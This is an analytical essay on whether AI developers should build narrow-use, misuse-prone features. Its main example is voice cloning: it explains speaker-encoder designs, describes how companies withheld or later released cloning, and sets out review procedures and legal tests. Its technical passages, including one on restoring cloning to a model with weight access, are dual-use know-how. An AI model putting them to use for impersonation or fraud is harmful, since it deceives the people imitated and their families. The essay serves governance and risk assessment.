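# Deciding whether to build AI capabilities whose legitimate uses are few and narrow

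## What the decision is and what the choices are

Some features of AI systems have few good uses and many harmful ones. A feature is something a product or model can do that its developer could leave out while the rest still works. Examples include copying a particular person's voice, identifying a stranger from a photograph, and the nudifier, a tool that turns a picture of a real, clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Developers have to decide whether to build such features and in what form, and regulators, customers and journalists then have to judge those decisions. Much of the argument is about legitimate uses, meaning uses that are lawful and that the people affected have agreed to or could reasonably accept.

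Suppose a small team has a text-to-speech system. A user types a sentence, picks one of twenty voices recorded by paid actors, and gets back a recording. Users now want to upload a recording of someone and have the system speak in that person's voice. Some of these users are losing their own voices to disease. But the team also knows that scammers have used AI voices to pose as relatives in distress, as celebrities and as politicians, as Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* describes. The team has to decide whether to add the upload feature.

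### How a system copies a voice

The basic design is several years old. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Google from three separately trained neural networks.

The first network, the speaker encoder, takes a few seconds of someone's speech and produces a list of 256 numbers that represents the voice. The researchers trained it on 36 million short recordings from 18,000 people, adjusting it until recordings of the same person gave similar lists and recordings of different people gave dissimilar ones. The next network, the synthesizer, uses the list and the typed text to produce a chart of how much energy the sound should have at each pitch from moment to moment. A vocoder then turns the chart into sound. To copy a new person's voice, a user supplies a clip of about five seconds,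 without a transcript, and nobody has to retrain the networks.

The synthesizer needs a list of numbers for each voice, but it works the same way wherever the list came from. A developer can store twenty lists, one for each actor, and ship the system without the encoder that makes new ones. When Jia and colleagues had listeners rate naturalness on a five-point scale, the version with stored voices scored 4.12 and the version with the encoder scored 4.07. On a second set of recordings, the scores were 3.90 and 3.89. The encoder did not make the speech sound more natural, so leaving it out only removed the ability to imitate people who were not in the training data. The researchers could also pick lists at random and get voices unlike any speaker in the training data, so a developer can offer a variety of voices without copying anyone.

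Some recent systems take in the reference recording as a string of audio codes placed before the text, and some train the encoder together with the rest of the model. Developers can still separate cloning from the other capabilities. The Qwen Team trained its speaker encoder jointly with the main model, but its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists ten speech models in one family, of which only five can clone a voice. Four of the others use preset voices, and one uses voices that the user describes in words.

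Voxtral TTS is a still plainer case. The French company Mistral released it in March 2026 and, according to its *Voxtral TTS* page, retired it that October in favour of a newer model. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that the full system can imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio, but Mistral left the encoder out of the files it offered for download. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* warns that trying to clone a voice with those files produces an error message. The preset voices work normally.

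A feature that is easy to leave out may also be easy to put back. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) starts from a model that makes video with sound but has no control over whose voice speaks. The researchers added one small layer and trained the model for a fairly short time. In a test on 674 pairings of a speaker with a text, it produced a closer likeness than five strong systems that specialise in cloning, on all three automatic measures. An outsider can do this only with access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Leaving cloning out therefore keeps it out if our team runs the system on its own servers, but if the team publishes the weights, it mostly delays whoever wants cloning and gives them some extra work.

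Voice copies have improved a great deal since 2018, when listeners rated Google's copies of new speakers 3.28 out of 5 for likeness and rated two genuine recordings of the same person 4.67. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on a phone. On an automatic scale of 0 to 100, its copies scored 81.2 for likeness to the speaker, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. Because the scoring was automatic, this doesn't show that people would find the copies more like the speaker than genuine recordings. But the team can no longer count on poor quality to limit the harm.

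### Few uses, few users, little value

People who argue about features like this one tend to conflate three claims: that the feature has few distinct legitimate purposes, that few people would use it legitimately, and that its legitimate uses are worth little to the people who have them. Any of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, narrating holiday videos in a clone of one's own voice is a single purpose, but it might attract millions of people and matter very little to each of them.

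Restoring a lost voice is close to the opposite. Motor neurone disease (MND) destroys the nerves that control movement, including speech. The MND Association's *Guide for journalists* (2026) puts the number of people living with it in the UK at more than 5,000. Over 80% of people with the disease have changes to their speech, and some lose it entirely. In 2022 the charity launched a free e-book that people read aloud to record their voices for later use, and by its count 569 people with MND registered for it that year. These people would be a very small share of the team's users.

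People with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, often regard the likely loss of speech as one of the worst things about the disease, according to *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*. The usual communication aid gives them a generic voice.

*Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), which the film and television director Ian Barry wrote with his speech pathologist, describes the difference. Barry's speech began to slur in 2008. The first software he tried, in 2024, built a voice from 50 set phrases that he recorded after years of decline, so the voice was also slow and slurred. In 2025 he used the company ElevenLabs, which cloned his voice from a short recording made before the illness. That May he used the clone to deliver an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry about a dispute over his land.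 He calls such tools "survival tools".

Barry would have gained some of the same benefits from any fluent synthetic voice. For instance, he noticed that the minister interrupted him less, and he credits the clarity and pace of the speech. The team's preset voices could already provide that, but they couldn't sound like him. When the team weighs cloning, it should count only the benefit of sounding like himself, because that is what Barry would lose if the team said no.

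Barry and El-Wahsh also argue that what they call hypothetical risks should not hold up voice cloning, since we do not withhold beneficial technologies because someone might misuse them. This seems too strong as a general rule. Many countries require prescriptions for powerful painkillers to limit misuse, and patients still get the drugs. Barry's story is good evidence that somebody should be able to offer cloning to a man in his position, but much weaker evidence that everybody should be able to upload any recording.

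In their defense, ElevenLabs could give Barry the service free because it had a general cloning product to sell. A tool for a few thousand patients might never have paid for itself. How much this matters depends on what a small-scale service costs, and that cost is falling. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* describes doctors who cloned patients' voices before surgery to remove much of the tongue, working offline on one clinician's workstation. A clinic like that can do without a public upload button, but someone still has to supply it with a model.

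### Five choices

The upload button looks like a yes-or-no question, and the team in fact has at least five options.

| Choice | In the voice case | What the team gives up | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | Offer preset voices only | Every use that needs a particular person's voice | Almost everything, since it can build later |
| Build a narrower version | Let users clone only their own voices | Legitimate uses that fall outside the limit | It can move the limit, if the system runs on its own servers |
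| Restrict access | Give full cloning to approved users, such as speech clinics | Legitimate users who never apply, or whom it wrongly refuses | It can approve more users, and can cut users off if it hosts the system |
| Delay | Hold the feature back until a date or until some condition is met | Whatever good the feature would have done in the meantime | It can release at any time, but cannot give the time back |
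| Release in full | Let anyone upload any recording | Control over who gets copied | It can close a hosted service, but cannot recall downloaded copies |

A narrower version limits what the feature does, and restricted access limits who can use it. Narrowing aims to keep most of the legitimate uses and remove most of the harmful ones, so it matters a lot where the team draws the line. For example, the team might add a consent check that tests whether the speaker has agreed, instead of a tick-box that relies on the user's word. If the check requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud, Barry, whose clone came from an old recording, might well fail it.

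"Do not build" covers two choices. Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment is a decision to stop building or using one that already exists in some form. The boundary between them is blurry for speech systems, because a developer may need an encoder, the part that turns a recording into a voice, to make its own preset voices. In July 2025, the French laboratory Kyutai published a speech model and a collection of ready-made voices but withheld the encoder "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025), so it had built voice cloning without releasing it. A team that says it "didn't build" a feature that is sitting on its servers can still decide to release it quickly, and a thief or a careless employee can leak it.

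Hume AI, which makes conversational voice systems, went further with its EVI 2 model. Its chief executive, Cowen, wrote in *Introducing EVI 2, our new foundational AI voice model* that the company had deliberately made the model unable to clone voices without changes to its code. Customers could instead use sliders to make a stock voice deeper or more nasal. This is a decent substitute for someone who wants a distinctive voice for an app, but not for someone who wants their own voice back.

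Delay can be sensible if something useful happens during the wait. For example, OpenAI previewed its Voice Engine to a few partners in 2024 partly to encourage banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). But a third of people with MND die within a year of diagnosis and more than half within two, so for them an eighteen-month delay is often the same as a refusal.

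Full release is the hardest choice to reverse, at least when it means publishing the weights. Kyutai's later model, Pocket TTS, accepts any recording as the voice to copy. Its terms forbid cloning without "explicit and lawful consent", but the software runs on the user's own computer, and the terms can't stop it from running. Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection also offers the model with cloning removed, and at one point it listed 32,600 downloads with cloning and 35,800 without. If Kyutai deleted the cloning version, the copies already downloaded would still exist.

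A developer can also offer a capability through one channel and withhold it from another. Mistral kept voice cloning out of its downloadable files, but its paid service, which the company could still switch off, accepted a one-off reference clip, according to Mistral's *Speech Generation* guide.

A developer can nearly always release a system more widely later, but can restrict it again only while the system stays on the developer's own machines. That is a reason to start small when there is little evidence to go on, but not a decisive one, because the people who go without the system in the meantime can't get that time back.

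### What it means for restraint to hold

Suppose the team decides against the upload button, and a year later someone asks whether the restraint held. This could mean three things.

Successful restraint could mean that the developer kept to its decision. By that measure, Hume's restraint failed. Hume AI now invites customers to "clone any voice from a sample" on its *Empathic Voice Interface* page, and Tom's Guide's *AI voice cloning is exploding* traces the change to the next version of the model, EVI 3. Kyutai's restraint failed within about six months, based on the January 2026 date its *Text-to-speech* page gives for Pocket TTS.

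It could mean that the capability stayed unavailable from others. This can fail even if the team keeps its own promise, and in voice cloning it has failed, since anyone can download ZONOS3-Mini. One developer has little control over whether others offer the capability, but it can avoid being the one that makes it available or makes it much better or easier to use.

Saying that the restraint held could also mean that harm stayed lower than it would have been with a release. If criminals commit 100 voice frauds a year with other companies' tools, and would commit 120 if the team released its own, then holding back prevents 20 frauds. Those 20 are the marginal harm, the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway. The restraint has held in this sense even though 100 frauds still take place, and even if the total climbs to 200 the following year for unrelated reasons. If the criminals would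 only have used the team's tool in place of another company's, holding back prevented nothing.

An observer can check the first two by looking at what the developer sells and what everyone else offers. Most people care about lower harm, but that is much harder to establish because establishing it requires estimating what would have happened if the team had said yes.

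## Raising the question before the feature is built

When someone on the speech team first suggests the upload button, turning it down takes one meeting. Six months later, an engineer has trained the encoder, a salesperson has promised cloning to a customer, and several people want to see their work used. Saying no is then much harder, even though the arguments about fraud and patients are the same.

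The team also knows least at the start, when nobody can tell how good the copies will be or whether a consent check will work. That is a reason to ask again before training and before release, but a poor reason to skip the first discussion, since the team can decide to learn more before it builds anything. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a way for outsiders to assess an AI system and the process behind it. They want assessors to start early because problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix then. They assume this without testing it, but it mostly fits what other researchers have learned about abandoned systems.

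### When organisations stop

In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) investigated why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They first reviewed research papers, journalism, and reports from industry and civil society. They checked the first 50 results from each search source and kept 48 works, found 32 more through the references, and later added another 80 to fill gaps.

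They drew six kinds of reason from these works. Ethical concerns include discrimination, invasion of privacy and misuse. Stakeholder feedback means objections from employees, users, campaigners or the people a system affects. Development problems include bad data and poor accuracy. Organisational dynamics include a change of priorities or a manager withdrawing support. The other two are legal concerns and a shortage of money, time or expertise.

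A review can't establish how common these reasons are, so Chappidi and Singh then looked for cases. They used the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its notes on organisations' responses for words such as "termination" and "suspension", and found 143 entries. They excluded 52, including those where the organisation had only updated the system or had brought it back. That left 91 cases of abandonment from 2016 to 2025. In 77 (85%), the organisation abandoned the system only after deploying it. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and about 5% during a pilot.

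They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. The respondents described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned, 5 they thought their organisations should have abandoned, and 23 they considered justified.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 or 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 or 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 or 23 | 14 |
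| Shortage of resources | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |

Most cases had more than one reason. The survey column combines the 12 abandoned systems with the 5 that went ahead. Where the table gives two numbers, the paper's text and summary table disagree. The discrepancy is large for organisational dynamics, though on either count it is one of the rarer reasons in the database. Among the ethical concerns, bias or discrimination came up in 41 cases, and privacy or security also came up in 41.

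Incident databases miss the ideas that managers turn down in meetings, because no journalist writes about them, so the 85% can't be read as the share of all abandoned AI systems that are abandoned late. Chappidi and Singh acknowledge this, and their survey points the other way: respondents placed only one of the 12 abandoned systems at the deployment stage. But the survey covered only 28 people, recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, so it can't show how often teams stop in time either. The database does show that dozens of organisations dropped a system over objections they hadn't heard or hadn't acted on before people were using it.

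Some of those objections could have been raised from the start. One developer abandoned a system for predicting criminality only after finishing it, even though there had never been a way to measure criminality. In the survey, by contrast, a team that wanted to identify high-risk labour operations on fishing vessels stopped while still defining the problem. It had no reliable data on which vessels were offenders, it worried about discrimination and privacy, and the people it consulted told it not to build the system.

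The five systems that respondents wanted stopped were meant to summarise press coverage of Congress and policy, predict software bugs, help manage security vulnerabilities, extract details from leases, and detect disease outbreaks. Respondents objected for reasons such as development problems and a shortage of resources, and did not mention an ethical concern in any of the five cases. In the lease case, the respondent had warned that the model might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". These cases are some evidence that organisations override their own staff, but not that they do so over features like voice cloning.

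Most respondents also reported no particular process for deciding whether to build a system at all.

### What a late decision costs

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to get rid of algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of them, at least one organisation dropped the system, usually after deployment. A campaign typically starts when people discover the system or the harm it does. They gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner, who eventually decides whether to repair the system, drop it or leave it unchanged. An owner who drops the system still has to wind it down and deal with the damage.

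Abandoning a deployed system can take years. Arkansas used an algorithm that cut the hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and the state took about three years to abandon it. The state then had to pay $460,000 to three people who had sued, while hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid patients worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement. Most organisations that abandoned a system after deployment did not reverse the decisions already made with it.

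How hard it is to withdraw a system depends on what else relies on it. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a standalone chatbot fairly easily, whereas officials in Arkansas had to scramble to find another way of allocating care. On the day it launched, the upload button would be closer to the chatbot. A year later, an audiobook publisher might have built its production around it, and someone like Barry, the director who cloned his lost voice, might depend on it to speak, so withdrawing it would take his voice away again.

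A company can also sell or revive a finished feature after a customer abandons it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software.

Announcing a plan early gives critics a chance to object while the owner can still easily change it. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before the public heard of it. Missouri, by contrast, published its plan for an algorithm to allocate home care, and legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what the algorithm would do. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who gave this kind of notice sometimes dropped the system before it could hurt anyone. A company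 has more reason than a state government to keep its plans quiet, because its competitors will also read the announcement.

Johnson and colleagues picked cases with a public campaign and plenty of documentation, so they would also have missed a quiet refusal in a meeting. They worked from public sources, in which few owners gave their reasons.

### Reviews inside Google, Microsoft and IBM

A few refusals from inside companies became public. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews, describes how internal panels at three companies blocked or narrowed AI projects.

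In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud unit to help it decide whom to lend to. Google thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. A more senior council at Google also held back new services for reading emotions.

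Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's board of about 20 department leaders considered a request to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. It declined, concluding that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy.

Microsoft developed software that could copy a voice from a short sample before its Sensitive Uses panel reviewed it. The panel spent more than two years on the review and consulted the company's president. It had to weigh restoring the speech of people with impairments against the risk of political deepfakes, which is much the same problem our team has. In February 2021 Microsoft fully released the product, with restrictions. The company would verify that the speaker had consented, and trained staff would approve purchases.

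The panels at Google and IBM turned down features that nobody had yet built for the client, while Microsoft's panel narrowed one that already existed. This is consistent with early refusals being easier, but there are only a handful of cases, and the companies chose which ones to describe.

Google has since rearranged its reviewers several times. Its Responsible Innovation team conducted over 500 reviews in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. The team's founder left in January 2024, and 90% of its members moved to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form. By February 2026, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approved model releases, and products built on the models went through expert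 risk reviews and other launch forums. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors also advises on the long-term risks of advanced AI. Reviews at launch can still stop a release, but by then a team has usually built the feature.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review still exists and has grown. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In 2025 the company added a programme that advises teams early on about new capabilities that its formal policies may not cover. It has also said that it declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Outsiders can't tell from the number of submissions how many features the reviewers stopped, or how many ideas teams dropped because they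 expected a refusal.

### A procedure for the proposal stage

A small company can use a simpler system than Microsoft's, but it needs to settle in advance which proposals get a review, who takes part and who decides.

**What triggers a review.** Microsoft's reviewers take a case when foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Voice cloning probably qualifies because of the fraud it makes possible, but an enthusiastic engineer could argue the point for weeks. A small team would do better with questions of fact that anyone can answer yes or no:

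- Does the feature imitate, identify or expose a particular real person?
- Can a user apply it to someone who hasn't taken part?
- Would the team be unable to take it back after release?
- Does the proposal name only one or two legitimate uses?

A yes to any of these questions should require a written proposal and a review before anyone gathers data or trains a model. The same questions should apply to changes in an existing product, including the removal of a safeguard. Otherwise the team can reach full cloning through a series of small updates that nobody thought worth discussing.

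Anyone on staff should be able to ask for a review, and someone should have to answer by a set date. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a former AI engineering lead at Microsoft who complained that he knew of no system there for tracking a concern from first report to resolution.

The person proposing the feature should present it and answer questions, but not vote. For our team, the reviewers might be an engineer who understands which parts of the system can be separated, whoever handles abuse reports, and someone with no stake in the product's success. The engineer matters because, without one, the others may think they have to either include cloning or abandon the product.

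That disinterested person will often have to come from outside. Kim and colleagues favour outside assessors because internal ones have conflicts of interest, though they note that outsiders may not get access to important information. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool and interviewed six experts, so their evidence is encouraging but early. Appointing outsiders also doesn't guarantee that a review body will last. Google closed an external ethics council about ten days after forming it, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*.

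One named person, whose pay doesn't depend on the feature, should be able to stop the work. By default, nobody should build the feature until this person agrees, because a team that can carry on during the review has little reason to finish it. An executive at LivePerson, which makes customer-service chatbots, had the authority to stop work, and he told Fortune (2021) that he had cancelled several projects that would have used customers' data to predict their behaviour. Because such a person may leave, the power should belong to the post. If the chief executive can overrule the decision, the chief executive should have to do so in writing.

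Hollanek and colleagues designed a toolkit for companies that must comply with the European Union's AI Act. Before a team describes the intended use of its system, the toolkit requires it to define the problem, explain what the AI would contribute, compare this with the best existing practice, and summarise criticisms and past incidents. It also gives examples of companies that decided against AI, including one that chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The researchers left their results from user testing for later papers, so we don't yet know whether teams that use the toolkit drop more bad ideas. Still, the questions are sensible, and IBM's board seems to have reached its answer on fever detection by asking about existing practice.

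With a few additions, the speech team's record could fit on a page.

| Entry | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Some users are losing their speech and want to sound like themselves. Others want familiar voices for videos and games. |
| What exists already | Our twenty preset voices, and cloning services from other companies. |
| Who could be hurt | People whose voices a user copies without asking, and people whom a caller deceives. |
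| Past incidents | Scammers have used AI voices to pose as relatives, celebrities and politicians. |
| Choices considered | Preset voices only; own voice only; access through speech clinics; delay; full release. |
| Decision and reason | No public upload for now, because of the risk of fraud. Ask three clinics whether they would use a restricted version. |
| Disagreement | One engineer thinks that clinics will reach too few patients. |
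| Who decided | Name and date. |
| Reopen if | A consent check works on recordings made before an illness, or two clinics ask for access in writing. |

A team that decides against building a feature can also record what would reopen the decision. Google's committee told its sales staff that credit scoring would have to wait until research on unfair bias had caught up with the company's ambitions. This is better than a flat no because it identifies the obstacle, but it doesn't specify who judges when the research has caught up. A condition such as "a consent check works on old recordings" is easier to settle, particularly if the team writes down the test and the pass mark beforehand.

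Chappidi and Singh also recommend that organisations write down the conditions for returning to an abandoned system. Some of their respondents said that they might revisit a project given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Those conditions make sense if the project stopped for lack of staff, but extra staff time doesn't address the problem if it stopped because of fraud.

New facts, such as a confirmed case of fraud that used the team's own tool, should be able to reopen a yes as well. A competitor's launch is a harder case. It may reduce the marginal harm of a release, but almost every feature gets a competitor eventually, so the team should re-examine its estimate of harm and not treat the launch as permission. Hume and Kyutai both withheld cloning at first and later offered it. If they had published their conditions for offering it in advance, outsiders could check whether those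 conditions had been met or the companies had just changed their minds.

### The people who describe the benefits

The team that proposes a feature usually understands it best, so that team writes the description of the benefits that everyone else relies on. The team also usually wants to build the feature, so its description can be one-sided even if everyone is honest. For example, the engineer who suggested letting users upload recordings for voice cloning has probably exchanged emails with a man who is losing his voice, but has never met the woman who will send her savings to someone imitating her grandson.

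In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), a member of Google's ethics staff explains that his group had to convince product teams that ethics would improve their products. If they weren't convinced, "it's not like they stop making the product." An internal reviewer in that position will be tempted to suggest modest improvements that a product team might accept, and to keep quiet about whether the product should exist.

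Reviewers can also be biased toward rejecting a feature. A reviewer who approves a feature that ends in a scandal will be blamed for years, but nobody will blame her for the patients who go without a feature she rejects. When Google's committee turned down credit scoring, some borrowers may have missed out on loans that a better system would have approved, but they won't complain because they will never know.

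One partial remedy is to divide up the writing. The proposer describes the benefits, and someone else describes the harms and makes the best case for the nearest alternative, which here is the preset voices. The proposer should also put numbers on the benefits, such as how many people will use cloning in its first year to replace a lost voice, and someone should check those numbers if the team releases the feature. This is untested common sense, but people tend to forecast more carefully when they know someone will check the result.

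Chappidi and Singh suggest that costs can persuade managers whom ethical arguments do not. A reviewer could add up the likely price of lawsuits, regulatory investigations and public opposition and put the total in the proposal. Their example is Alpaca, a language model that Stanford took offline. Critics had worried about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the expense of running it. However, a refusal based on cost lasts only until the cost falls, and voice cloning has become very cheap. A reviewer whose real objection is fraud should put that objection on record.

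An internal panel is still not independent. A campaigner at the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but that he didn't think they were realistic. He preferred outside oversight. US congressman Bill Foster argued for regulation, saying that companies asked to give up profits will point to their shareholders and competitors.

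Regulation doesn't necessarily make companies ask the question early either. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright and sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data, accuracy and security. But as Hollanek and colleagues point out, the Act is written on the assumption that a company will build the system. With their toolkit, a company first writes a justification for building it, which the Act doesn't require.

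## Testing whether the legitimate uses are few

Few proposals will list only one or two legitimate uses, because anyone who wants to build a feature can think of ten. A salesperson on the speech team could list dubbing, audiobooks, podcasts, brand voices, satire, birthday messages and replacement voices for people who have lost theirs in about a minute. Reviewers have to work out how many of these uses need the feature.

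### Listing the uses and striking some out

It helps to describe each use as something a person is trying to do. "Dubbing" is a market that covers at least two different aims. A viewer may want to follow a French film in Spanish, while the director may want the lead actor to sound like himself in Spanish.

For each use, the reviewers then ask whether a less dangerous feature would serve that person about as well. If it would, they strike out the use. It may be a good use, but it gives the team no reason to build the more dangerous feature. Reviewers of dangerous pathogen research similarly require scientists to show that no safer method would answer the same question.

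The speech team has three features to compare. The safest is a set of preset voices, including voices a user designs by writing a description. The next safest is cloning with a live check, in which the speaker must read aloud a sentence the system has just chosen. The most dangerous is cloning from any recording, whether or not the speaker takes part.

| Use | Does it need a particular person's voice? | Least dangerous feature that would do |
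|---|---|---|
| Narrating a training video | No | Preset voice |
| Giving a brand a distinctive voice | Usually not | Designed voice |
| Turning a novel into an audiobook | No | Preset voice |
| Dubbing a film so that foreign viewers can follow it | No | Preset voices |
| Dubbing a film in the original actor's voice | Yes | Cloning with a live check |
| Narrating one's own audiobook | Yes | Cloning with a live check |
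| Fixing a misread line in one's own podcast | Yes | Cloning with a live check |
| Saving a voice before an illness takes it | Yes | Cloning with a live check |
| Testing software that detects cloned voices | Yes, but volunteers will usually do | Cloning with a live check |
| Restoring a voice that is already lost | Yes | Cloning from any recording |
| Hearing a dead relative again | Yes | Cloning from any recording |
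| Satirising a politician | Yes | Cloning from any recording |

Eight of these twelve uses need a copy of a particular person's voice, so voice cloning has several legitimate uses. But only three need cloning from any recording, which the proposed upload button would offer. The list therefore supports building some form of voice cloning, but gives much weaker support to the upload button the salesperson asked for.

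Some of these entries are debatable. A company might want to keep using the voice of an actor who has been in its advertisements for years, and only a copy of that voice would work. But the company already has a contract with the actor, so it can ask the actor to pass a live check.

Satire is the hardest case because a satirist will rarely get the politician's consent. It can still be legitimate, since a politician could reasonably accept being mocked in a sketch that nobody takes for the real thing. A human impressionist can often do the job, and an exaggerated impression is usually funnier than a perfect copy. A near-perfect clone differs mainly in that listeners might believe it, which helps a forger more than a comedian. But a comedian who can't do voices would lose something without the clone, so the team should leave satire on the list and record that loss.

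The number of rows means little by itself, because a proposer could split "audiobooks" into novels, textbooks and children's stories, and an opponent could merge everything into "entertainment". The reviewers should look at which rows remain and what the people in those rows would lose if the team decided not to build the capability.

A list also leaves out uses that nobody has thought of yet. This is a fair objection to refusing a feature with many possible applications. It is a weaker objection to refusing the upload button, since most new uses of synthetic speech will probably work with a preset voice or a willing speaker.

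The same exercise is much quicker for a nudifier. Shoppers who want to see themselves in a new coat don't need the software to show them naked. An artist can generate a nude of someone who doesn't exist. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of an operation, but can do that with a medical tool in a clinic, with the patient present. That leaves adults who want fake nude pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner, and they could use a tool that checks consent. None of these legitimate uses needs a tool that undresses anyone in any photograph.

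### Tests that courts and legislators already use

For decades, judges and legislators have dealt with tools that are mostly harmful. Few of their laws apply directly to voice cloning, but the team can use their tests.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Sony was not liable for selling Betamax video recorders, which people used to copy television programmes. The majority held that a seller is not liable for its customers' copying if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded a programme to watch it later, which the majority considered fair use. The majority declined to specify how much lawful use counts as substantial.

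This test is very permissive, because a product can pass even if many customers break the law with it. The history of the video recorder supports being permissive. Film studios sued Sony in 1976, and within a decade or so they were making a lot of money from home video, a use that few people would have listed when the lawsuit began. But the studios feared losing revenue, which a court can order someone to repay, whereas no court order can restore the privacy of a woman whose classmates have passed around a fake nude picture of her.

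The Court added a limit in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software that had some lawful uses, but people mostly used it to copy music and films. The Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The evidence included the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for piracy, and their failure to develop filters, though the Court noted that this failure would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

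Congress had already taken a stricter line on tools for breaking copy protection, such as the encryption on a DVD. A 1998 law bans supplying a tool that meets any one of three conditions: it is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" this protection, it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention, or it is marketed for circumvention.

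Such a tool can be illegal even if it has some lawful users. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants had published a program that decrypted DVDs, and argued that people needed it to play their own discs on Linux computers. The judge ruled against them because the program's purpose was to break the encryption. Every three years the US government grants exemptions for particular acts of circumvention, including some by film teachers, but these exemptions don't legalise selling the tools. A teacher can therefore be allowed to copy a clip but have nowhere lawful to buy the software. Our team would create the same problem if it told patients they could clone their old voices but gave them no way to do it.

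A 1968 US law on eavesdropping bans making, selling or possessing a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The law has exceptions for government agencies and phone companies. The Senate committee behind it gave the example of a transmitter disguised as the olive in a martini. An ordinary small microphone is not illegal merely because a spy could use it. In 2014 a man who had sold StealthGenie, an app for secretly monitoring other people's phones, pleaded guilty under this law and was fined $500,000.

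With the olive in mind, our team can usefully ask which parts of a design mainly help the people who would misuse it. A system that works on three seconds of noisy audio greatly helps a scammer with a clip from social media, but it does little for an author recording an audiobook, who can spend an afternoon in a quiet room. It also helps patients who have only a few old recordings, but the team could serve them through clinics.

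### Chemicals with little peaceful use

The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and requires the types and quantities to fit those purposes. Chlorine is therefore lawful when a waterworks uses it to treat water, but it counts as a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

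A purpose test works well when someone can check what the user does. It doesn't help much in deciding what to give strangers, because the speech team can't see what a new customer intends. The treaty has inspectors who visit declared sites, but someone who downloads a speech model can run it at home without inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1. One of the guidelines for listing a chemical there is that it has "little or no use for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The treaty still allows each country up to one tonne of these chemicals in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. One of the listed nitrogen mustards is still available to patients as a medicine for a cancer that affects the skin.

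Because the legitimate uses are few, the treaty allows a small, supervised supply. For the speech team, that would mean offering voice cloning from old recordings to clinics but not on the public website.

### Laws about copying a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, is one of the few laws aimed at tools that copy voices. It lets people sue anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

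This test is hard to apply to our team's product because the answer depends on what counts as the tool. The text-to-speech system as a whole mostly reads text aloud in preset voices, but the speaker encoder exists to copy particular people. Even if the test covers only the encoder, the team could argue that most of the copying is authorised. A developer that wants an honest answer should apply the test to the feature it is thinking of adding, since almost any feature looks minor inside a large enough product.

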